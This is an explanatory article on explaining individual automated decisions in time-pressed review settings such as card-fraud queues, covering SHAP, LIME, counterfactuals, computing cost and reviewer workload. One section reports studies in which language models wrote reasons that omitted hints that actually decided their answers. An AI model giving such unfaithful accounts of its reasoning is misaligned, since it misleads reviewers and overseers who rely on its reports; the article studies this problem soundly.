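# Explaining individual automated decisions when people must decide quickly

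## What is an explanation of a single decision, and who needs one?

Banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies use software to score individual cases, for example by estimating how likely a payment is to be fraudulent or a patient is to get worse. Often a person has to act on the score within seconds or minutes, and later someone may ask why the case came out as it did. A per-decision explanation is an account of why one particular case received its output, rather than how the system works in general. Researchers have worked on explaining the outputs of AI systems since the 1970s, and some laws now require explanations of certain decisions.

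### A payment on hold

For *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a large online retailer whose card fraud model gives every order a score between 0 and 1000. The retailer's system approves orders that score under 500, about 82% of the total, and rejects those above 617, about 3%. Orders in between go to a human fraud analyst.

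Suppose a customer orders a laptop from a phone she bought last week, for delivery to her sister's flat, and the order scores 590. The payment is put on hold and added to an analyst's queue. When he opens the case, he sees the score, the two addresses, the goods, the location of the internet connection, the browser and device, and the card's history. He can approve the order, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who will usually investigate further or contact the customer. Other orders are waiting behind hers. His time budget is the seconds or minutes he can spend on one case, given the number of cases and staff.

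The score of 590 is the system's output, and here it serves as a recommendation to a person who still has to choose. The decision is what then happens to the order. At 450 or 700, the software would normally have decided alone, and the output and the decision would have been the same thing. The analyst is the reviewer, the person who sees the output and must act on it. If the score points to fraud and he approves the order anyway, that is an override. If he declines an honest customer's order because of the score, that is overreliance, which means following the system's output when it is wrong. The retailer loses the goods and pays the card processor a surcharge when a fraudulent order is approved, and it may lose the sale and perhaps the customer when an honest order is declined.

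### Explaining the score

Regulators do not agree on what an explanation is. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares several definitions. US banking agencies ask how a system uses its inputs to produce its outputs, while the OECD asks whether the people affected can understand how the outcome came about. The US standards agency NIST uses a broader definition. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) counts any evidence, support or reasoning about a system's output or process as an explanation, whether or not it is correct or intelligible, and treats correctness and intelligibility as separate tests.

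A simple model makes it easy to see how a per-decision explanation differs from a general one. Logistic regression, a long-established method for scores of this kind, multiplies each input x by a fixed weight w, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The list of weights is a general explanation because it applies to every order. The products for the laptop order are a per-decision explanation because they show the analyst what raised and lowered this customer's score. For example, using invented figures, an unfamiliar delivery address might add 1.2 to her sum, and eight years of undisputed purchases might subtract 0.9.

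The retailer's model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no such list of weights, so separate software has to calculate each input's contribution. In an earlier experiment with the same retailer, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, showed the analyst the six largest contributions out of 111 inputs, with red for those that raised the score and green for those that lowered it. This kind of display is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. The calculation method determines whether those numbers are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually produced the score.

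### From the score to the decision

Even a perfect explanation of the 590 score would not explain the decision on the customer's order. The analyst might approve it because the same card paid for a parcel to the same flat last Christmas, a fact that may not appear anywhere in the six red and green lines. The decision also depends on the threshold. If the retailer lowered its upper limit from 617 to 580, the order the analyst would have approved would be rejected without review, even though its score, the contributions and the explanation of the score would all be the same.

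Some outcomes are not decided by anyone. On Pix, Brazil's instant-payment network, a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of the network in which a transfer goes through by default if no analyst reaches it in time. For each transfer, the simulator logs whether a score rule, an analyst or the expiry of the hold determined the result. When the hold expires, the transfer goes through because the queue was too long, and analysing the model will not reveal that.

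The system that produces the decision is usually called a socio-technical system, meaning software together with the people, roles, rules and incentives around it. At the retailer, it includes the two thresholds, the analyst's freedom to escalate and his employer's practice of judging him on speed as well as correctness. An organisation that explains only its model has explained one component of this system. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that the final decision is what has to be explicable. It may still be acceptable to use a model that nobody can explain, if the people who use it can give their own sufficient reasons for what they did.

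### Three readers and their clocks

The analyst reads an explanation to learn where to look and whether to depart from the score this time. He has very little time. In the retailer's experiment, analysts took an average of 51 seconds per order when they had the score and the order data. On Pix, the decision must be made within the half-hour hold, part of which is spent waiting in the queue. In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues afterwards, the analysts asked for context that the six lines lacked, such as how the highlighted inputs fitted with past decisions and whether the information in them was accurate. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so they wouldn't have to scan the whole order.

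The customer is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. She wants the laptop, and if she cannot have it, she wants to know whether she can fix the problem or dispute the refusal. She needs to know the outcome immediately, but the reasons can usually follow hours or days later. Since September 2026, Brazil's rules have entitled a Pix user who contests a fraud marking to a decision within seven days. A counterfactual explanation is often useful to the customer. It names a change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome, for example "delivery to your billing address would have gone through". Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, add that such explanations help most when they concern something the person can control.

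Explaining a fraud decision is harder because the retailer does not know whether it is writing to the cardholder or to a thief with her card number. A thief could learn how to avoid detection from a full list of what raised the score.

The checker is anyone who examines the decision afterwards, such as an auditor, a regulator, a court or an appeals officer. They want to establish what happened and whether it was right, often by comparing the case with many others, and may start weeks or months after the decision. A Pix user has 80 days to contest a transfer, and a fraud marking lasts five years, longer than an analyst is likely to remember the case. The checker can wait for the analysis but cannot recover facts that nobody stored, so they need a decision record, which contains the inputs, model version, threshold, screen contents and human actions needed to reconstruct one decision. Pérez-Cruz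 and colleagues summarise international guidance for insurance supervisors, under which auditors and supervisors are likewise expected to need fuller technical information than policyholders.

For the laptop order, the line on the analyst's screen might read "new device; address not seen with this card; eight years without a dispute". The message to the customer might read "we could not confirm that you placed this order; please call us". The checker's file would hold the order data as of 14:02, the model version, the 590, both thresholds and a log of what the analyst opened and clicked.

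These texts are not interchangeable. The analyst would run out his minute reading the file before he found the three facts that matter. The analyst's line would leave an honest customer unsure what to do next, and would suggest to a thief that an older phone might work better. An auditor could not use the customer's message to test anything.

Beaudouin and colleagues give a parallel from driving. The person supervising a partly self-driving car needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist ahead. An engineer investigating the crash afterwards needs a detailed account of the car's processing, which would be useless to the driver. Phillips and colleagues defend brevity on the same grounds with the example of a tornado warning, which gets people moving even though it omits the forecasters' reasons for issuing it. A short explanation can be written from a full record,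 if someone kept one, but not the other way round.

### Does an accurate model need explaining?

A retailer might reply that none of this matters if its model stops more thieves and fewer honest customers than any alternative, because that could be reason enough to use it.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins argues against requiring AI in general to explain itself. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it can do, regardless of who or what makes it. A parent can demand that a child explain why she hit her brother, but nobody minds if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing. One of his examples of a decision that needs no explanation is card fraud detection, where the model flags a payment, the bank locks the card, and the customer confirms that the payment was hers. False alarms are annoying, but Robbins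 thinks all anyone should care about is whether the model performs well compared with other methods.

Robbins also argues that an explanation lets a person control a decision only if that person can already tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. But if we know the acceptable considerations, he argues, we can write them into ordinary rules and do without machine learning. He advises keeping machine learning away from decisions that require reasons and using it freely elsewhere.

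His point about decisions and deciders seems right, but it counts against his own example. In his version, the customer makes the final decision. At the online retailer, an analyst can decline the order without asking her, and the software normally rejects it with no human involved if the score is above 617. The same model can therefore fall on either side of Robbins's line, depending on the workflow around it. The catch is less convincing, because knowing which considerations count is different from knowing how much each counts, and a model with 111 inputs is useful because it weighs them. An analyst can see that an "unfamiliar address" is only a typing error without being able to write a formula for fraud.

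Others emphasize results more generally, and Buijsman reviews several of them. Alex London argues that medicine has long relied on treatments whose workings nobody understood, and that preferring explainable systems to accurate ones can harm patients. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that a reliable process justifies belief in its results even when it is opaque. Maya Krishnan adds that one can look for discrimination in the pattern of outcomes without examining how the model works. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract.

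Buijsman replies that even if only outcomes matter, they depend on what the reviewer does with the system's output, and reviewers often do the wrong thing. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive scored 55.5% on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. The system didn't help because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where it disagreed with them. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort with the more accurate one.

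An accuracy figure describes performance across all cases, so a reviewer can't use it to tell whether the case he is reviewing is one of the errors. Accuracy can also be a poor measure of how well the job is done. In the retailer's experiment, about 15% of orders were fraudulent, and analysts who saw the model's score judged roughly 82% of orders correctly. Approving every order would have been correct about 85% of the time but would have stopped no fraud.

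An example from Robbins shows how overreliance can develop. He describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and he argues that it cannot do harm because, if it misses one, the caller is no worse off than without it. In a footnote, he records a colleague's worry that operators may stop suspecting a heart attack unless the software flags one. If that happened, the misses would do harm, and measuring the software's accuracy alone would not reveal that harm.

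So reviewers need some grounds for departing from the output, but it is less clear that today's explanations supply them. Buijsman concedes that most experiments with feature attributions and counterfactuals find little or no improvement in people's decisions, though he is hopeful because of a few studies in which researchers tailored the explanation to the task. In the retailer's experiment, explanations slowed the analysts without measurably improving their decisions, though only three analysts took part. These results are evidence against particular displays, but they do not show that a reviewer can do without reasons.

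Debates about reviewers tend to leave out the customer. Robbins thinks the explanation that secures human control should go to the person using the system, since a loan applicant who hears that her debt ratio counted against her cannot tell whether it should have. He allows that she may be owed an explanation for other purposes, such as contesting an error. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, gives equal standing to two roles of explanations, supporting the autonomy of the people who decide and giving the people affected grounds for trust. The woman with the laptop cannot dispute an accuracy rate, but if someone tells her that the address was the problem, she can dispute the claim that she has no connection with it.

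## How is an explanation for one decision computed, and can it be trusted?

The red and green lines on the fraud analyst's screen come from a calculation that runs after the model produces its score. There are several ways to do this calculation. Some take microseconds and others most of a minute, and two of them can give different reasons for the same score. A small example with invented figures shows how the most widely used method works.

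### Dividing a score among three inputs

A bank's model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and the bank holds every payment that scores 0.50 or more. One payment scores 0.80. It comes from a new device (A), goes to a foreign merchant (B) and is for a large amount (C). A payment with none of these features would score 0.10, so the explanation has to divide the 0.70 difference among the three features.

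The difficulty is that the effect of one input depends on which others are present. A new device raises the score by 0.10 if nothing else about the payment is unusual, but by 0.40 if the merchant is foreign. These are the model's scores for every combination, with ordinary values in place of the missing inputs:

| Unusual inputs present | Score v |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A (new device) | 0.20 |
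| B (foreign merchant) | 0.20 |
| C (large amount) | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.25 |
| B and C | 0.30 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 |

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for players who earn a profit together and have to share it. Each player's share is the amount by which joining the group raises the profit, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the idea to the inputs of a model in 2017 under the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give the formula for the share of input i, which in the notation of the table is

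φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The score v(S) is what the model produces when only the inputs in S have their real values, and n is the number of inputs. The first bracket is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three inputs it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when S has two. The shares are therefore

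φ(A) = 1/3 (0.20 − 0.10) + 1/6 (0.60 − 0.20) + 1/6 (0.25 − 0.15) + 1/3 (0.80 − 0.30) ≈ 0.283

φ(B) = 1/3 (0.20 − 0.10) + 1/6 (0.60 − 0.20) + 1/6 (0.30 − 0.15) + 1/3 (0.80 − 0.25) ≈ 0.308

φ(C) = 1/3 (0.15 − 0.10) + 1/6 (0.25 − 0.20) + 1/6 (0.30 − 0.20) + 1/3 (0.80 − 0.60) ≈ 0.108

Before rounding, the shares add up to exactly 0.70. Shapley proved that only this division meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the whole, an input that never changes the score gets nothing, two inputs with identical effects get equal shares, and if a model is the sum of smaller models, its shares are the sums of theirs. These are good reasons to prefer the method to an improvised one, but none concerns what a reader will conclude from the result.

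### What the list leaves out

A foreign merchant or a new device alone raises the score from 0.10 to only 0.20, far below the level at which the bank holds a payment. Together they raise it to 0.60. The analyst's screen would show "foreign merchant +0.31, new device +0.28, large amount +0.11", and he might wrongly conclude that each of the first two is a serious warning sign by itself.

Rewriting the table as a set of rules shows where this information goes. The score starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.10 for a new device, 0.10 for a foreign merchant and 0.05 for a large amount. It rises by a further 0.30 if the new device and the foreign merchant occur together, 0.05 if the foreign merchant and the large amount do, and 0.10 if all three do. These rules reproduce every score in the table. The Shapley formula splits each joint increase equally among the inputs involved, so the new device gets its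 own 0.10, half of the 0.30 and a third of the 0.10, for a total of 0.283. The analyst can't see from this total that almost two thirds of it depends on the merchant being foreign.

The omission can lead him to a wrong prediction. Suppose he confirms that the device belongs to the customer. If he subtracts the device's 0.283 from 0.80, he gets 0.517, which would keep the payment on hold. But the model would score the corrected payment at 0.30, and the bank would release it.

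Nadel and Wettenstein describe a remedy, the Shapley interaction value. For two inputs, it is one input's share when the other is always present minus its share when the other is always absent. This gives 0.475 − 0.125 = 0.35 for the new device and the foreign merchant, 0.10 for merchant and amount, and 0.05 for device and amount. It can now be computed quickly for models built from decision trees, but the online retailer's 111 inputs form 6,105 pairs, and somebody would have to choose which to show.

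### Searching for a change that releases the payment

To find a counterfactual explanation, software searches for a changed payment x′ that is as close as possible to the real payment x but scores below the threshold:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.50

Here f is the model and d measures how much the two payments differ. In the example, only three single changes are possible. The payment would score 0.30 with a familiar device and 0.25 with a domestic merchant, and the bank would release it in either case. With an ordinary amount, it would score 0.60 and stay on hold. The large amount therefore added to the score but made no difference to the decision, which the list of attributions could not have shown. If the bank raised its threshold to 0.65, an ordinary amount would also be enough to release the payment.

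The search found two correct answers, so a message to the customer that mentions only the device is true but incomplete. A counterfactual can also list more changes than necessary. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends counterfactuals for disputes and for review by analysts. In its sample message, a payment would have gone through if the amount had been under £120 and the merchant had been in the customer's own country. A message of that form would be misleading for the payment in the example, because changing the merchant alone was enough.

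The search is harder with real inputs because an amount can take thousands of values, and there is no natural way to decide whether £500 less is a smaller change than a different country. The designer has to settle that in advance by choosing d, and also has to exclude changes nobody could make, such as giving the customer an older account.

### Why exact shares are expensive

An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's score for every combination of real and replaced inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Three inputs require the eight scores in the table, twenty would require about a million, and the retailer's 111 would require about 2.6 × 10³³, too many for any computer to calculate.

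Shortcuts exist for some kinds of model, but probably not for neural networks in general. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note that the problem is "#P-hard" for neural networks, which computer scientists regard as even harder than NP-hard. They timed the standard exact software on a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. It took nine seconds to explain one output of a network with about a million combinations, and it ran out of memory with more.

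Their own method avoids listing the combinations by proving upper and lower limits for groups of them at once. It found exact shares among 2²⁵ combinations in a little over five minutes. For a network with 60 inputs, it bounded each share to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but it failed to produce useful limits on three other datasets with fewer than 60 inputs. The method is valuable for checking faster ones but much too slow for most queues.

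### Faster methods

The simplest economy is to evaluate only a sample of the combinations. KernelSHAP does this and then fits a linear model to the resulting scores. It weights each combination by

ω(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. With these weights the fitted coefficients approach the true Shapley values as the sample grows. KernelSHAP works with any model because it uses only the scores and never looks inside.

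KernelSHAP's running time depends on the size of the sample. In *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), it took 6 milliseconds per case on time series with 10 samples and 26 with 50. Samples that small give rough estimates. On three tabular datasets in *FastSHAP* (2021), KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of a rival method, or 250 to 1,000 with an improved sampling method. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025), Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues found that it took between 53 and 43,125 seconds to explain 1,000 cases across six datasets, or up to 43 seconds per case. A single run also doesn't show how large its error may be. To find out, Boetius and colleagues took the largest runs their hardware allowed and repeated each one 100 times, which took between two and six minutes in total.

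For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley shares without sampling. A tree applies a chain of yes-or-no tests to the inputs and ends at a "leaf" that holds a number. Each leaf depends only on the tests that lead to it, however many inputs the model has, so it works like one of the rules above, such as "add 0.30 if the device is new and the merchant is foreign". Each input's Shapley share of a single rule is a simple fraction, and the software can add these shares over all leaves and trees to get the input's share of the model's output. According to *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), TreeSHAP has become nearly a default choice for fraud models built with XGBoost, a popular program for combining decision trees.

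Nadel and Wettenstein timed the computation of explanations on a public fraud dataset with 397 inputs and a model of 100 trees. The standard software explained 472,432 cases in 151 seconds, about a third of a millisecond each, and their own version took 6 seconds for the whole set. Speed also depends heavily on the type of tree model. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, a study of software that detects network intrusions, Tolay (2026) found that explaining a single case took 3.3 milliseconds with XGBoost and 126 with a random forest, the kind of model the online retailer uses. Explaining 5,000 cases took 1.5 seconds with XGBoost and almost 12 minutes with the random forest, although the two models were about equally accurate.

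LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, does not aim at Shapley values. It creates many slightly altered copies of the case, obtains the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear model g that imitates the real model f near that case:

minimise Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + a penalty on large coefficients

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and π(z) gives more weight to those closest to the original. The model g is called a surrogate because it stands in for the real model, and its coefficients are the explanation. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), LIME used 200 copies per case and a narrow weighting that kept the fit local.

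A surrogate fitted only to the held payment and its three single changes would assign weights of 0.50 to the new device, 0.55 to the foreign merchant and 0.20 to the large amount. These weights correctly predict the effect of changing one input. But they add up to 1.25, so the surrogate would predict a fraud probability of −0.45 for a payment with none of the three features. It describes only payments close to this one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that LIME is slower than TreeSHAP and less stable.

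Another approach is to do most of the computation in advance. FastSHAP trains a second neural network to predict the Shapley values, so explaining a new case takes one pass through that network. In the FastSHAP paper's tests on images, training took between 2.5 and 11.5 hours. After that, 1,000 explanations took about 2.4 seconds, compared with 7 to 18 hours for KernelSHAP. However, the second network may have learned the wrong values. Alkhatib and colleagues compared its output with accurate Shapley values on 25 datasets, using R², a measure that equals 1 for a perfect match and drops below 0 when the predictions are worse than guessing the average. FastSHAP scored above 0.99 on some datasets, 0.04 on a census dataset and −0.62 on another.

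Alkhatib and colleagues built the attributions into the model instead. Their network computes a number for each input and adds these numbers to get its prediction, so the attributions always account for the whole output. It explains 1,000 cases in two to five thousandths of a second. However, the numbers are not guaranteed to be Shapley values, and on the dataset where FastSHAP scored −0.62, this network reached only 0.33. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar approach with a larger pretrained model and reports an average of 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP, with an R² of 0.96. Without the part of the training that rewards correct attributions, the same model structure reached an R² of only 0.18.

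### Which methods fit a live queue?

The measurements come from different machines, models and datasets, so only the large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Setting | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions built into the model | Six tabular datasets, Alkhatib and colleagues | 0.002–0.005 ms |
| TreeSHAP, XGBoost, large batch | Payment fraud, Nadel and Wettenstein | 0.3 ms |
| TreeSHAP, XGBoost, one case at a time | Network intrusion, Tolay | 3.3 ms |
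| TreeSHAP, random forest | Network intrusion, Tolay | 126 ms |
| KernelSHAP | Six tabular datasets, Alkhatib and colleagues | 0.05–43 s |
| Exact enumeration | Neural network, about a million combinations, Boetius and colleagues | 9 s |

Whether a method is fast enough depends on where in the process it runs. If the software must produce the explanation before it approves or blocks a payment, it may have only about 50 milliseconds. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* uses this limit and recommends TreeSHAP for every payment and counterfactuals only for disputed or reviewed payments. On Tolay's figures, an XGBoost model would meet the limit but a random forest would not.

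*A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) proposes a bank system that stays under the same limit by running SHAP only on payments it flags as risky. The saving depends on how many cases qualify. At the online retailer, only about 15% of orders go to an analyst, so explaining just those would avoid most of the computing. Tolay tried to select the intrusion cases most worth explaining but saved much less, because covering about 90% of the attacks the model had missed still took roughly 70% of the computing.

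When a payment is held for a person to review, there is more time to compute an explanation because the software can do it while the case is in the queue. Even KernelSHAP's 43 seconds would go unnoticed if the wait is several minutes. The limit is then the number of cases, since one machine taking 43 seconds per case can explain about 2,000 a day. Counterfactual searches and short texts from a language model can usually be finished during the wait as well. For tabular models, then, computing time rarely prevents an explanation from reaching the analyst, and the time to read it is much scarcer.

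### The same payment with different reasons

TreeSHAP is exact, but the values it computes depend on what replaces a missing input. In the example, the replacement values come from an ordinary payment to a domestic merchant. Suppose the bank instead compares each payment with the customer's own history, and this customer lives abroad, so her ordinary payments go to foreign merchants. The model, the payment and its score stay the same, but the foreign merchant, the most important reason on the first list, drops to zero because replacing it with her ordinary value changes nothing. Her ordinary payment scores 0.20, and the formula divides the remaining 0.60 into 0.45 for the new device and 0.15 for the large amount.

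Both lists are correct. The first explains why the payment scored higher than the bank's ordinary payments, and the second explains why it scored higher than her own. An analyst needs to know which comparison the software made to understand what the numbers mean.

Nadel and Wettenstein describe three common choices of this baseline. The software can use one fixed set of ordinary values, estimate the missing input from the proportion of training cases that took each branch of a tree, or average over a set of real background cases. They consider the third the most accurate, but people have favoured the second because it is faster. On the fraud dataset, the standard software took 151 seconds with the second method, and they estimate it would take ten days with the third. Their own program finishes the third in 12 seconds. They also found that the standard software accepts a large background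 set but uses only its first 100 rows. If those rows are the oldest payments in the file, the software will compare today's customers with them.

Related inputs cause further problems. Currency and merchant country usually go together, so replacing one and keeping the other can produce a payment that never occurs, and the model's score for it may be arbitrary. Related inputs also share the credit for what they have in common, so each may look too unimportant to appear in a list of six. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* treats this as a separate threat to faithfulness. Tolay found a case of one input standing in for others. It dominated the ranking under XGBoost's built-in measure of importance, which is different from SHAP, yet a model retrained without it detected attacks almost exactly as well.

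Explanations can also change when the case barely changes. Tolay altered nine traffic measurements very slightly and kept only the altered cases for which the model gave the same answer with almost the same confidence. The five most important inputs typically stayed the same with the single tree and the random forest. With XGBoost, which was quicker to explain than the random forest, one of the five typically changed. The full ranking of inputs barely changed, but a reviewer sees only the top of the list.

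LIME can give different explanations for the same case because it draws its altered copies at random. Storing the random seed makes an explanation repeatable, but a different seed may still produce one that contradicts it.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied conflicts between methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal for which one method counted a bankruptcy against the applicant and another counted it in the applicant's favour. The data scientists cared mainly about which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures, the simplest of which is the proportion of the top k inputs that two explanations E₁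 and E₂ have in common:

agreement = | top k of E₁ ∩ top k of E₂ | / k

They then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on images, but methods tended to disagree more with more inputs and more complex models. They are therefore likely to disagree about a fraud model with 111 inputs.

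Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things, as the surrogate and the Shapley values did for the held payment. Others come from sampling error or a poor fit. The numbers alone are not enough to identify the cause. A common safeguard is to check that the attributions add up to the score, and Tolay's did, to within a few ten-millionths. But both lists for the customer abroad would also pass this check, so it cannot settle a conflict between them.

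### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. Some organisations use one only to turn attributions into a sentence, such as "held because a new device was used at a foreign merchant". That sentence can be no more faithful than the attributions, and it may be less faithful because it implies that the combination of device and merchant mattered. The combination did matter for this payment, but the three attributions don't show this.

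In other systems, the language model assesses the case itself and then generates an explanation. The explanation is more text from the same model, with no separate calculation behind it, and it may leave out what determined the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a hint to the prompt. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by showing models a series of examples in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern.

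*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports similar tests on models that write out their reasoning before answering. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, so these percentages may not hold for current ones, but the tests show that a long written argument can omit something that decided the answer.

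Two 2026 papers examine where the omission occurs and how to count it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* concerns differences between the reasoning that open-weight models write first and the answer they then give. Reviewers usually see only the answer, so they would miss a cue that appears only in the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* addresses how to count omissions. A text may allude to a hint without plainly admitting its influence, and the measured rate of faithfulness depends on whether the classifier accepts such an allusion as an admission.

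Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of the evaluation group METR argued in August 2025 that written reasoning can be highly informative despite such failures, especially when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps. This is a fair objection to dismissing all such reasoning, but it gives little assurance for a fraud queue. A model can often judge whether a payment looks suspicious without writing out any steps, so its stated reasons need not match the real ones.

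An organisation can test a stated reason by changing it and running the case again, much as *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses interventions to test a model's reasoning. If the stated reason for flagging a payment is that the merchant is foreign, but the model also flags the payment when the merchant is domestic, that reason was not necessary for the flag, though it may still have contributed. The test requires one more run for each reason, or several if the model's answers vary between runs.

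### Why a hurried reviewer cannot see the faults

The analyst cannot see any of these faults on his screen. He sees one list from one method, so he cannot tell when another method would give a different list. He sees the case once, so he does not know that a slightly different amount would have put a different input in the top six. The baseline is normally a software setting, and he has no button to remove the foreign merchant and rescore the payment.

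He can check the facts. He may find that the "new" device is a phone the customer registered last month under another name, which is a good reason to distrust the score but doesn't show that the explanation was unfaithful, because the error was in the data. If the facts are right, he can only ask whether the reasons sound sensible for a fraud. A new device and a foreign merchant do, but they would sound just as sensible if the customer were on holiday with a new phone, or if the score had mostly come from something else.

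Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 23 studies. They write that methods such as SHAP and LIME give a doctor a plausible account of an output rather than the reasoning that produced it, and that such an account can raise confidence without making the decision more correct. During a resuscitation, the doctor has only seconds to judge the explanation. Some reviewers may not look for conflicts. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care clinicians for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* and found that contradictory explanations did not trouble them much as long as the alert was accurate.

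More time alone would not solve the problem. Krishna and colleagues gave 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, with no time limit. Most had used explanation methods before. In 86% of their answers, they either used a rule of thumb, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. An analyst with a minute, one list and no training in the methods is unlikely to do better.

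Software can make some of the comparisons for the reviewer while the payment is waiting. In Tolay's tests, TreeSHAP explained a batch of 100 cases with XGBoost in 35 milliseconds. That is fast enough to explain 100 slightly altered copies of the held payment and remove any reason that appears in only some of them. Scoring the payment six more times, leaving out a different one of the six listed inputs each time, shows which omissions would have released it. Neither check shows whether the baseline should be the bank's other customers or the customer's own past, so the bank has to choose one before the queue opens and state it on the screen.

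## How many seconds does the reviewer have?

The time a reviewer has to read an explanation depends mainly on how many colleagues he has and how many cases arrive.

### Ten reviewers and 12,000 alerts

Suppose a bank employs ten fraud reviewers, and each has six hours a day for alerts after breaks, meetings and training. Together they have 10 × 6 × 3,600 = 216,000 seconds. If the software raises 12,000 alerts a day, the time budget is

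216,000 / 12,000 = 18 seconds per alert

The time available for each alert follows from the number of reviewers and the score at which the software raises an alert, so nobody at the bank has to choose it. If a manager lowers that score to catch more fraud and the volume rises to 15,000 alerts, the time for each alert falls to 14.4 seconds.

Suppose a review takes 15 seconds on average. The reviewers are then busy for 15 of every 18 seconds, so their utilisation u is 83%. The idle 17% may look like waste, but the team needs it because alerts come in bursts and some take longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before a review starts is

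wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time

At 83% utilisation the factor u/(1 − u) is 5. The bank now adds an explanation to the screen, and the reviewers read it:

| Extra reading time | Time per review | Utilisation u | u / (1 − u) | Alerts left unreviewed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 s | 83% | 5 | 0 |
| 1 s | 16 s | 89% | 8 | 0 |
| 2 s | 17 s | 94% | 17 | 0 |
| 4 s | 19 s | 106% | Queue keeps growing | About 630 |

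Adding two seconds per alert, barely enough time to read one short line, more than triples the factor. With four extra seconds, the team can finish only 11,368 alerts a day. The bank must then accept the software's output for the other 630 or so without review, or start the next day with a backlog. The bank would need 13 reviewers instead of ten to bring utilisation back to its old level.

The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random, at a steady average rate, while the reviewers are at work. It also assumes that review times vary widely, that reviewers take alerts in order of arrival and that no alert expires. It describes a single reviewer with a single queue. If each of the ten reviewers has a separate queue, the average wait rises from 75 seconds to almost five minutes when reading adds two seconds. If they share a queue, the wait rises from about 4 seconds to about 25, according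 to the equivalent formula for ten reviewers. Sharing makes the waits much shorter, but they still grow more than fivefold, and sharing doesn't reduce the 630 leftover alerts.

Real queues can lose more alerts than simple division suggests. In their simulation of Pix, Zeimarani and colleagues let arrivals vary over the day, assumed a median review time of six minutes, and set the alert volume to fully occupy five analysts. The share of alerts that expired unreviewed was 2% with six analysts, 19% with five, 59% with four and 77% with three. Simple division would give only 20% with four and 40% with three. One likely reason is that analysts in an overloaded team keep opening payments whose hold is about to end, and some of these go through before the review is finished.

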